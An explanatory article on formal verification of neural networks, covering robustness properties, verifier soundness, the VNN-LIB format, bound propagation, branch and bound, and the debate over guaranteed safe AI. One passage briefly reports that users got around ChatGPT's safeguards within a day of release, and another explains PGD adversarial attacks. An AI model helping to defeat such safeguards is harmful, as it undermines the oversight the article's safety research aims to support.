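# Formal verification of machine-learning models, and how verifiers and explainers depend on each other

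## Background: classifiers, robustness, verifiers and explainers

Formal verification of machine-learning models uses mathematical proof to determine whether a trained model satisfies a stated property for every input in some region, not just the inputs that were tested. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. Demand for verifiers comes mostly from fields where a wrong output has serious consequences. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous systems, robotics and cybersecurity among the applications that need such guarantees.

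Explainers are programs that report which parts of an input account for a model's output. Some also prove that the report is correct. For neural networks, they do this by calling a verifier many times, so the speed of verifiers limits what these explainers can do.

### Classifiers, logits and margins

A classifier is a function that takes a list of features and returns one class from a fixed set. Features are the numbers or categories that describe a single case. For a photograph, they are the pixel values. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it has 3,072 features.

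A neural network classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. If the margin is positive, the network predicts that class. Checking a prediction therefore reduces to checking the sign of one number, and most verification problems for classifiers take this form.

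The network computes its logits in layers. Each unit, or neuron, forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple function called the activation. The most important activation in this field is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph is two straight pieces joined at a corner, so a network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into regions and the output follows one linear formula inside each region. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) note in *FAME* that exact verification is possible for such networks but quickly becomes intractable at realistic sizes.

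### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two features, two ReLU neurons and one output:

m(x1, x2) = 1 + 2·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2)

Here m is the margin of class A over class B. The network predicts A when m is positive and B otherwise. At the input of interest, (0, 0), both ReLUs output zero and m = 1, so the network predicts A.

At (1, 0) the margin m is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. At (−1, 1) both ReLUs are zero again, so m = 1. At (0, 1.2) the first ReLU gives 0 and the second gives 1.2, so m = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The prediction there is B, so raising x2 from 0 to 1.2 with x1 fixed at 0 changes the class.

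### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often very slightly, so that a model's classification changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. Adversarial examples became a large research subject after 2013, when two groups independently found that following a model's gradients produces them efficiently. One of the groups also showed that image-recognition networks are easy to fool this way. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. It can also be made to a physical object, as when researchers made a road-sign classifier fail by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

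Defining a "slight" alteration requires a measure of distance, and the literature uses several, called norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and ℓ0 counts how many features changed. The distance between two points can depend on the norm. The point (1.2, 1.2) is at ℓ∞ distance 1.2 from the origin, but at ℓ2 distance of about 1.7 and ℓ1 distance 2.4. The point (0, 1.2) is at distance 1.2 under all three because only one feature changes. Verification work most often uses ℓ∞, under which the inputs within distance ε (the radius) form a box, since each feature may move up or down by up to ε independently. For CIFAR-10, the usual radius is 8/255, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

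Local robustness is the property that the predicted class stays the same everywhere in that region. For an input v with predicted class c:

for all x with ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, the classifier assigns x to class c.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, instead start by defining adversarial examples. An adversarial example exists if some x within distance ε has a class other than c, and the classifier is ε-robust if no such x exists. The existence of an adversarial example is the exact negation of the condition that every input in the region keeps class c, so any adversarial example is a counterexample to robustness. The small network is not robust at (0, 0) with radius 1.2, and (0, 1.2) is the counterexample.

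### Tests, attacks and verifiers

A test runs the model on a chosen set of inputs and checks the results. On the small network with radius 1.2, a natural test would use the centre of the square and its four corners. The margin is 3.4 at the corner (1.2, −1.2) and 1 at the other four points. All five pass, but the network is not robust, because m ≤ 0 in two thin triangles next to (0, 1.2). The triangles together cover about 0.7% of the square, so a hundred random inputs miss them roughly half the time. Covering the input region with tests is harder still for an image, which has thousands of features instead of two.

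An attack deliberately searches for a counterexample. A common method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers the margin and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. At (0.5, 0.3) on the small network, the margin is 1 + x1 − x2, so an attack starting there lowers x1 and raises x2. Once x1 drops below zero, the margin becomes 1 − x1 − x2 and the attack pushes x1 back up. The point then hovers around x1 = 0 while x2 climbs to 1.2, and the attack succeeds. From (−0.5, −0.5) it fails, because both ReLUs are zero and the margin is flat, which leaves no direction to follow. The flat part covers three-eighths of the square, and the attack also slides onto it from any start with x1 above zero and x1 + x2 below zero, so it fails from half of all starting points.

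A successful attack settles whether a network is robust around an image, but a failed one leaves the question open. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly throughout the region, but researchers usually estimate it by running several attacks and counting the images on which all of them fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this estimate is only an upper bound, since a stronger attack may exist. They give the example of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% robust accuracy at radius 8/255. Training against attacks helps a great deal. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% robust accuracy for the most robust of the 98 networks that the RobustBench leaderboard lists for the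 same setting. Of every 100 test images, attacks still make this network misclassify about 18 that it otherwise gets right, and the evidence for its robustness on another 75 is that the attacks failed.

A verifier has to account for every input in the region. The region contains infinitely many real-valued points, so the verifier cannot run the network on each one. Instead, it reasons about the network's formula over whole sets of inputs at once, using relaxations (simpler constraints that contain all the true behaviour) and splitting the problem into cases. This takes much more computation than an attack, so many verifiers run an attack first and begin the proof only if the attack finds no counterexample, as *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes.

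### The three answers, soundness and completeness

Given a model and a property, a verifier answers "proved", "refuted" or "unknown". If the answer is "refuted", the verifier gives a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the model on that input. It provides no comparable evidence for "proved" unless it also outputs a proof that can be checked. It answers "unknown" when its method is too coarse to decide or it runs out of time.

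A verifier is sound if it never answers "proved" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it never answers "unknown". Neither property is worth much alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran seven verifiers designed for ordinary software on 912 problems about neural-network code. One of them, 2LS, made no mistakes but answered "unknown" on 894 problems.

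Soundness matters more than completeness, because people will rely on a "proved" result. Developers often give up completeness to gain speed. A verifier that works only with relaxations can fail to prove a true property, because the looser constraints admit behaviour the real network never shows. Zhou and colleagues stress that a bug in the program can break soundness, however rigorous the method is on paper. The scoring at VNN-COMP reflects these priorities. A correct "proved" or "refuted" earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

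The labels in competition files run the opposite way from what a newcomer expects. Ladner and colleagues explain that each specification there describes a counterexample, so the verifier's task is to look for a violation. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define the standard format for these files. In their terms a query is satisfiable if some input meets all its conditions at once, and unsatisfiable otherwise. For the small network at radius 1.2 the conditions are:

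−1.2 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.2, −1.2 ≤ x2 ≤ 1.2, and m(x1, x2) ≤ 0.

The input (0, 1.2) meets all of them, so the answer is "sat", meaning the network violates the property being checked. With ten classes, the last condition becomes a list of nine alternatives, one for each other class that could have the highest score.

| Answer | Label in competition files | What it means for local robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | unsat | No input in the region changes the class |
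| Refuted | sat | The verifier has found an input that changes the class |
| Unknown | unknown or timeout | The question stays open |

### Explainers

Local robustness concerns whether a prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly, while an explainer addresses why the model made that prediction, usually by naming the features that mattered. The best-known explainers are heuristic. LIME queries the model on random variations of the input and fits a simple linear model to the answers. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using a rule from cooperative game theory, which in practice is mostly approximated. Anchors searches for a short if-then rule that holds on most of the inputs it samples. All three sample the model's outputs and report estimates, so users have to judge the quality of those estimates by experiment. Huang and Marques-Silva cite evidence that explanations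 from well-known methods without formal guarantees can be plainly wrong.

A formal explainer returns a set of features and a proof that the prediction cannot change as long as those features keep their values, whatever values the others take. If no feature in the set is superfluous, the set is an abductive explanation. A verifier can check this guarantee because it is a "for all" statement like local robustness, except that some features are fixed and only the rest may vary.

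### Three meanings of "certified"

Papers in this literature use the word "certified" in largely unrelated senses. Most often it describes a proven robustness claim. A certified radius is a distance within which the prediction provably does not change, and certified training makes such proofs easier to obtain. Usage is loose even within this sense. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "certified techniques" for methods such as randomized smoothing, which evaluates a model's predictions under random noise and gives a statistical guarantee, and they list formal verification separately.

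In software development, "certified" can also mean that a program has been proved correct, normally in a proof assistant, a tool in which a person writes a mathematical proof and the computer checks each step. Roy and colleagues formalised their file format in one such tool, Agda, so that developers can later prove properties of the verifiers that read it. A program certified in this way might have nothing to do with robustness, and verifiers that compute certified radii have usually not been proved correct themselves.

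"Certified" can also mean that a regulator has approved a whole product, such as an aircraft or a medical device. Ladner and colleagues say that formal guarantees are essential for certification in safety-critical applications, but a proof that one network's predicted class stays the same within 8/255 of one image would be at most a small part of the evidence a regulator considers.

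## What a proved property says, and what it leaves out

A property has two parts. The precondition P picks out a set of inputs, and the postcondition Q states what the outputs must satisfy for those inputs. For a network f, the verifier has to decide whether

for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that both conditions are usually linear, for example an upper and a lower limit on every input. A "proved" answer covers only the inputs that satisfy P and the requirement in Q, so its value depends on how well people chose the two conditions.

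### Kinds of property

For local robustness, P is the box of inputs around a given image, and Q is the condition that the original class's logit is higher than all the others. Writing them takes no domain knowledge beyond the image's class, so robustness is easy to specify for almost any classifier.

Other properties need expert knowledge. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and the networks built for it are the oldest benchmark in the field. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a network that takes five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles and speeds) and outputs one of five advisories: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the software wrote properties for it. Under Property 3, the network must not output "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

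To turn this into a precondition, someone has to replace "directly ahead" with an interval of angles. An intruder just outside the interval may be equally dangerous, but the proof does not cover it. The postcondition is also weak. It excludes only one of the five advisories, so a turn towards the intruder would satisfy it.

Networks that output a quantity need different conditions. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment maker, has proposed a test case in which a network estimates how much working life a component has left. One kind of property requires the estimate to lie in a certain range when the sensor readings lie in matching ranges. Another, monotonicity, requires that the estimate not rise if a wear indicator rises and the other readings stay the same.

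Monotonicity is easy to check by hand on the small network m(x1, x2) = 1 + 2·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2). The margin never rises when x2 rises, because x2 appears only in the subtracted term. The margin is not monotone in x1. With x2 at 1.2, it is 1 at x1 = −1.2, falls to −0.2 at x1 = 0, and returns to 1 at x1 = 1.2.

Engineers often want a controller, a program that repeatedly measures a system and adjusts it, to provide stability, meaning that the system returns to its target state after a disturbance. The usual proof needs a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If the controller and the physics together take state x to state g(x), the postcondition is V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x in a region around the target except the target itself. For example, if x is a drone's height error and each step halves it, V(x) = x² works because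 V drops to a quarter of its value at each step. The engineers must also show that the state never leaves the region, since V might rise outside it. Because g includes a model of the physics, an error in that model can make the proof worthless even if the verifier works correctly.

### Properties of two runs, and VNN-LIB 2.0

A counterexample to an ACAS Xu property can be a single input, but a counterexample to monotonicity is a pair of inputs. Several other useful properties compare two runs. Local equivalence requires two networks to give similar outputs on the same input. Developers want this after they retrain a network or quantise it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Global robustness requires that a small change to any possible input, including inputs nobody has collected, causes only a small change in the output.

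The small network has a form of global robustness. On each of its linear pieces, moving both features by at most ε changes m by at most 2ε, so the same limit holds for every pair of inputs within ε of each other. Any input whose margin is above 2ε or below −2ε therefore keeps its class, while inputs closer to the boundary may change class. A network with continuous logits that predicts more than one class always has a boundary somewhere, so it cannot keep every input's class fixed under such changes. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a recent property, confidence-based robustness, that also allows inputs near the boundary to change class.

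Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification queries, could not express such comparisons directly because, as Roy and colleagues explain, it assumed one network with one input and one output. Developers worked around this by merging two copies of a network into one larger model file. The verifier then could not reuse limits it computed for one copy on the other, and the checked file differed from the files people would run.

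Version 2.0, which Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced that December, lets a query declare several networks. Leaving out the line with the version number, a query for the small network's monotonicity in x2 looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output M float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input Z float32 [2])
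  (declare-output N float32 [1]))
(assert (== X[0] Z[0]))
(assert (<= X[1] Z[1]))
(assert (< M[0] N[0]))
```

The query is satisfied by two inputs with the same x1, where the second has an equal or larger x2 and a higher margin. No such pair exists, so the answer is "unsat" and the network has the property. The "equal-to" line specifies that f and g are the same model file. For a retrained or quantised copy, the query's author would instead write "isomorphic-to", which means the same structure with different weights. In both cases the verifier can apply its deductions about one network to the other, which Roy and colleagues say drastically improves efficiency.

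Version 2.0 also allows a network to have several inputs and outputs, such as a photograph together with data about it. Queries can constrain values in hidden layers and must state the number type of each variable, which matters when a program rounds its arithmetic. As in version 1.0, a query must state the negation of the property to be proved.

The people who set the problems adopted version 2.0 quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version 2.0 specification. The verifiers handled most of these files and fell back to version 1.0 when a file contained a construct they did not support.

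### Properties that are true but uninformative

A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust at every radius. It is also weakly monotone, because its output never moves the wrong way. On the CIFAR-10 test set, which has the same number of images in each of its ten classes, its accuracy and robust accuracy are both only 10%. Expert-written properties can also allow such models. For example, a network that always outputs "strong left" satisfies Property 3 of ACAS Xu.

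A proved property is also limited by the choice of inputs. Ideally P would contain every input the network will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set, so the usual substitute is a collection of small regions around known inputs. Robustness in these regions doesn't guarantee robustness elsewhere. For example, the small network is robust at (0, 0) with radius 0.9, since the lowest margin in that square is 0.1. It also predicts A at (0, 0.95), but there a change of 0.1 to x2 is enough to switch the prediction to B.

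For CIFAR-10, each box of radius 8/255 fills at most about one part in 10^3693 of the space of possible images. That figure exaggerates how little the proofs cover, because nearly all of the space is coloured noise that no camera would produce. Still, a new photograph will normally differ from every test image by more than 8/255 in at least one pixel value, and then none of the existing proofs apply to it. If a verifier proves robustness for 60% of randomly chosen test images, it is reasonable to expect about 60% for new images from the same source. This is only a statistical estimate, so a guarantee for a particular new image requires running the verifier on that image.

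### The embedding gap

People usually care about a whole system, of which the network is one part. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) works through the example of a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The road extends 3 units to either side of its centre line. At each step the wind's speed can shift by at most 1, and the position sensor can be wrong by at most 0.25. A neural network takes the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, c(x, y). The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

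The proof uses a condition on the network alone: whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre,

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The number 1.25 is what remains of the road's half-width after allowing for wind and sensor errors. The ideal response, y − 2x, would bring the car back to the centre if the readings were exact and the wind held steady. A wind shift can push the car 1 unit off centre. Sensor errors can add 2 × 0.25 for the current reading, which counts double, and 0.25 for the previous one. That leaves 3 − 1 − 0.75 = 1.25 for the network's deviation from the ideal response. A constant output can't stay within 1.25 of the ideal response, which ranges from −9.75 to 9.75.

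The argument then has three steps. A proof assistant shows that any controller meeting the condition keeps the car on the road, however long the journey. A verifier shows that the actual network meets a version of the condition stated for its own inputs. Finally, someone has to prove that the two versions match, because the software rescales positions from the range −4 to 4 metres into the range 0 to 1 before the network receives them. The limit of 3.25 metres, for example, becomes 0.90625. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for this last step the embedding gap. Verifiers cannot handle arbitrary conversion code, and proof assistants cannot handle networks of this size. The group's tool, Vehicle, lets an engineer write the condition once in metres and translates it for both the verifier and the proof assistant.

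Rescaling is a simple conversion, but text is much harder, as the competition's safeNLP benchmark illustrates. An encoder program turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and the network classifies the embedding. A verifier can prove that every point in a box of embeddings gets the same class. But a paraphrase of a sentence in the box can have an embedding outside it, where the proof does not apply. The box will also contain points that correspond to no sentence. Making the box larger takes in more paraphrases, but eventually it also takes in sentences with a different meaning, and a proof that all of them get the same label would then show that the network misclassifies some of them.

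### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that formal guarantees could underpin the safety of advanced AI systems, including ones more intelligent than people. They note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers can also miss failures that a determined attacker will find, and powerful AI is likely to create situations unlike any in the tests. They conclude that high-risk systems need a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components.

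The first is a world model, a mathematical description of what the system's outputs would cause. Without it, a verifier can only relate inputs to outputs, but harm depends on outcomes. In the car example, it consists of the rules for wind, position and sensor error. People are much harder to model, so the paper suggests allowing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

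A safety specification then defines which effects are acceptable. The paper ranks ways of obtaining this specification on a scale from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context). Hand-written rules for narrow properties, such as avoiding collisions, are at level 3.

The third component is a verifier, which in this paper may also give an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The paper's scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels count as strong guarantees. Ordinary testing is near the bottom.

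If all three components are right, the conclusion follows, but only relative to the world model. The paper gives a formula for the effect of errors in that model. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1%, that bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. A system that runs for a long time therefore needs an extremely reliable model, or one conservative enough to allow for its own errors.

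### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism concerns the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. In their example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the recipient and what happens afterwards. Forbidding only advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful does not solve the problem, because nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a network. A measurable stand-in for harm may work in ordinary conditions but fail once a capable system optimises against it.

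The paper gives only partial answers. It says engineers can choose conditions that are stricter than necessary, or specify the behaviour of a whole vehicle when they cannot define correct object recognition. It also argues that most other approaches to AI safety must formalise their goals too. This is a fair point about how hard the problem is, but it does not show that anyone can write the specification.

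Other critics doubt the world model. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) responds to objections from Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, among others. One disputed example is a proof that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make anything dangerous. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says such proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that specifies only that the temperature is below 50 degrees is imprecise, but a proof can safely rely on it if the claim is true. In reply to Dickson, Martinez Suñe adds that the approach does not require a zero failure rate, since a specification can limit the probability of harm.

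Ammann's reply works only if the model is also tight enough to prove something. A model that allows for every possible reaction to a sentence is sound, but no chatbot could be proved safe under it. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's post, calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gives a more concrete answer in the same discussion. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. Such a proof is much more plausible, though it leaves the board to judge what is harmful. Omohundro also concedes that proving properties of large language models directly is unlikely to be practical. He proposes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system's output take effect only if it comes with a proof that the gatekeeper can check.

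In early 2025 a defender of the programme in that discussion accepted that compelling demonstrations did not yet exist, and pointed to projects funded by ARIA, the British research agency, and others. *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) listed three applications for Vehicle that June, which were a network intrusion detector, a drug-delivery system and a drone controller. Engineers can write down a narrow requirement for each of these systems, which are very different from a general-purpose assistant that must do no harm.

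## How a verifier reaches a proof: bounds, relaxations and branching

To prove local robustness, a verifier has to show that the margin is positive everywhere in the region. It usually does this by computing a lower bound, a number that the margin provably never falls below in that region. If the bound is positive, robustness is proved. Verifiers rarely compute the exact minimum, because that usually takes much more computation.

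A short calculation gives the true minimum of the small network m(x1, x2) = 1 + 2·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2). ReLU(x1 + x2) is never more than ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), so m is at least 1 + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2). Within distance ε of (0, 0), that is at least 1 − ε, and m equals 1 − ε at (0, ε). The network is therefore robust at every radius below 1. The smallest margin is 0.4 at radius 0.6, 0.2 at radius 0.8 and −0.2 at radius 1.2. Nobody can do this by hand for thousands of neurons, so verifiers follow general procedures, and these three radii show where each procedure succeeds.

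### Interval bounds

The simplest procedure carries ranges forward through the network, one layer at a time. At radius 0.6, x1 lies between −0.6 and 0.6, and x1 + x2 lies between −1.2 and 1.2. After the ReLUs the ranges are 0 to 0.6 and 0 to 1.2. The margin is lowest when the added term is smallest and the subtracted term is largest:

m ≥ 1 + 2·0 − 1.2 = −0.2.

At radius ε the bound is 1 − 2ε, so intervals prove robustness only below radius 0.5. They fail at 0.6 because they combine neuron values that no single input can produce. The first ReLU is zero only if x1 is zero or negative, while the second reaches 1.2 only if x1 is 0.6. Interval arithmetic keeps a range for each neuron but ignores that the neurons share an input.

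The ranges are still useful because they show which ReLUs need further work. A ReLU passes its input on unchanged if that input is never negative in the region, and outputs zero if it is never positive. Only a ReLU whose input can have either sign is undecided ("unstable" in the literature). Both ReLUs in the small network are undecided at every radius because their inputs are zero at the region's centre.

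### The triangle relaxation

Suppose an undecided ReLU has input z between l and u, and output a. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced the ReLU by three linear constraints:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of a against z, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along the two lower sides, and the rest of the triangle consists of points that the relaxation allows but the ReLU cannot produce. In exchange, every constraint is linear, so finding the lowest margin becomes a linear program (LP), a type of optimisation problem for which reliable solvers have existed for decades.

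Write a1 and a2 for the two ReLU outputs in the small network, so that m = 1 + 2a1 − a2. The margin is lowest when a1 is small and a2 is large. The constraints that matter are therefore a1 ≥ 0, a1 ≥ x1, and the upper side of the other triangle, a2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + ε. Together they give

m ≥ 1 + 2·max(0, x1) − (x1 + x2)/2 − ε.

The right-hand side is lowest when x2 = ε. Moving x1 away from zero in either direction raises it, so the minimum is at (0, ε) and equals 1 − 1.5ε. At radius 0.6 the minimum is 0.1, which proves robustness. The relaxation does better than intervals because x1 appears in both terms and the solver must give it the same value in each.

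At radius 0.8 the bound is −0.2 and the proof fails, although the network is robust at that radius. The linear program reaches its minimum at x1 = 0, x2 = 0.8, with a2 = 1.2, whereas the real ReLU would output 0.8 at that input.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear programs become slow to solve for large networks, and their solvers make poor use of GPUs, the parallel processors on which neural networks run. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a faster method called CROWN. It keeps the upper side of the triangle but replaces the two lower sides with a single linear bound, a ≥ αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

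With one line above and one below each ReLU, no solver is necessary. CROWN starts from the formula for the margin and works backwards. Where a ReLU output has a positive weight, CROWN substitutes the lower line, and where the weight is negative, it substitutes the upper line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the input features remain. In the small network, a1 has weight 2 and a2 has weight −1, so the result is

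m ≥ 1 − ε + (2α − 0.5)·x1 − 0.5·x2.

Each feature can now move to whichever end of its range lowers the sum, which gives the bound 1 − ε − |2α − 0.5|·ε − 0.5·ε. The bound depends heavily on the slope α. At radius ε = 0.6, a slope of 0.25 gives 0.1, the same as the linear program, because the x1 terms cancel. A slope of 0 gives −0.2, no better than intervals, and a slope of 1 gives −0.8.

Zhang and colleagues set the slope to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. In the small network, u equals |l|, so this rule picks slope 1, the worst choice available. The rule uses only the neuron's own bounds, but the best slope also depends on what the rest of the network computes from the same inputs.

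On real networks the rule works better than this example suggests. An older method, Fast-Lin, always makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. With the rule, Zhang and colleagues proved robustness at radii 19% to 26% larger on average than Fast-Lin could, on large networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. They found these radii by binary search, raising the radius after each successful proof and lowering it after each failure. On the small network the same search would stop at 1/3 with slope 1, at 1/2 with intervals and at 2/3 with slope 0.25, while the true limit is 1.

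CROWN also handles curved activation functions, such as the S-shaped tanh and sigmoid. It bounds each curve above and below with tangents or chords, and the backward substitution is the same.

### Optimising the slopes

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so a program can search for a good slope without risking soundness. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting all the slopes in the direction that raises the bound. The method is now called α-CROWN.

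On the small network at radius 0.6, lowering the slope α towards 0.25 raises the bound at a rate of 1.2 per unit of α. The search starts at α = 1 with a step size of 0.1, so each step lowers α by 0.12. After five steps, α is 0.40 and the bound is −0.08. After six, α is 0.28 and the bound is 0.064, which completes the proof. Any α between 1/6 and 1/3 gives a positive bound, so the search doesn't have to reach the best slope.

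If the ranges l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. In deeper networks, optimising the slopes can give a tighter bound, because the ranges of neurons in later layers come from the same backward calculation and also depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Improving those slopes narrows the later ranges, which shrinks the later triangles. A linear program needs fixed ranges, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN soon gave tighter bounds than a linear program built on unoptimised ranges. A new linear program built on the improved ranges gave slightly tighter bounds still, but was much slower to solve.

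### Why a sound verifier may answer "unknown"

The best bound from the relaxation is −0.2 at radius 0.8, where the network is robust, and −0.8 at radius 1.2, where it is not. A negative bound can therefore occur whether or not the network is robust.

Running the network at the point where the relaxation is lowest can settle the question. At radius 1.2 that point is (0, 1.2), the familiar counterexample, which refutes the property. At radius 0.8 it is (0, 0.8), where the real margin is 0.2, so this input is not a counterexample, but infinitely many others remain unchecked. A verifier that has only this relaxation must then answer "unknown", because it has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

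SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that Ladner and colleagues describe, works this way. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three are inconclusive. On the small network, it should prove robustness at 0.6 and return "unknown" at 0.8. At 1.2, the result would depend on where the attack started.

### Branch and bound

A complete verifier continues from here by splitting the problem. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the usual procedure, called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original question. It then repeats these steps:

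1. Take a case and search it for a counterexample. If the search succeeds, answer "refuted" and stop.
2. Otherwise compute a lower bound for the case. If the bound is positive, the case is closed.
3. If the bound is zero or negative, split the case in two and put both parts on the list.

When the list is empty, the verifier returns "proved". For ReLU networks, verifiers usually split on the sign of one undecided neuron's input. In each half, the neuron is linear, so it no longer needs a relaxation.

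At radius 0.8, one split on the sign of x1 + x2 is enough to prove robustness. Where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, a2 is exactly x1 + x2. With slope 0.5 for the other ReLU, the x1 terms cancel and m ≥ 1 − x2, which is at least 0.2. Where x1 + x2 < 0, a2 is zero, and slope 0 for the other ReLU gives m ≥ 1. Both bounds are positive, so the network is robust at this radius. The best slope differs between the two cases, which is why verifiers optimise the slopes again after each split.

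| Lower bound on m | General radius ε | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − 2ε | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| CROWN, slope 1 | 1 − 3ε | −0.8 | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Triangle relaxation, or slope 0.25 | 1 − 1.5ε | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| One split on the sign of x1 + x2 | 1 − ε | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| True minimum | 1 − ε | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The number of cases in a proof depends on which neuron the verifier splits first. Suppose it starts with the sign of x1. The relaxation gives −0.2 at a point where x1 = 0, which is on the border between the two halves, so both bounds stay at −0.2 if the verifier keeps its old range for x1 + x2. If it recomputes that range in each half, x1 + x2 is below 0.8 where x1 is negative, and the bound there rises to 0.2. Where x1 is zero or positive, the bound rises only to about −0.07, so the verifier also has to split on x1 + x2, and the proof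 has three cases instead of two.

In a large network, repeated poor choices of which neuron to split can greatly increase the number of cases, so verifiers choose carefully. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested two common strategies in *Beta-CROWN*. BaBSR scores every undecided neuron with a quick estimate of how much splitting it would raise the bound. Filtered Smart Branching takes the best few candidates from such a ranking, computes actual bounds for each, and splits the one with the best result.

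Narrowing ranges inside each case also helps on real problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes Clip-and-Verify, an addition to the verifier α,β-CROWN that narrows ranges and discards parts of cases that cannot contain a counterexample. Its developers say it cut both problem size and running time by more than half when they verified Lyapunov functions.

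A verifier can also split the input region. At radius 0.8, it can prove robustness with intervals alone if it keeps halving the range of x1 wherever the bound isn't positive. It ends up with five strips, the narrowest running from 0 to 0.1. This works well for two features, but halving the range of every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image once would produce 2^3072 boxes. PyRAT, another competition tool, therefore splits inputs for small problems and ReLUs for larger networks.

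### Carrying the split into the bound

When CROWN is combined with ReLU splits, it uses the split conditions to simplify the ReLUs but ignores them when it minimises the margin. In the case at radius 0.8 where x1 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 0, both ReLUs are linear and the margin is exactly 1 + x1 − x2, which is never below 0.2 within the case. But CROWN minimises this formula over the whole square and gets −0.6 at the point (−0.8, 0.8), which is outside the case because x1 is negative.

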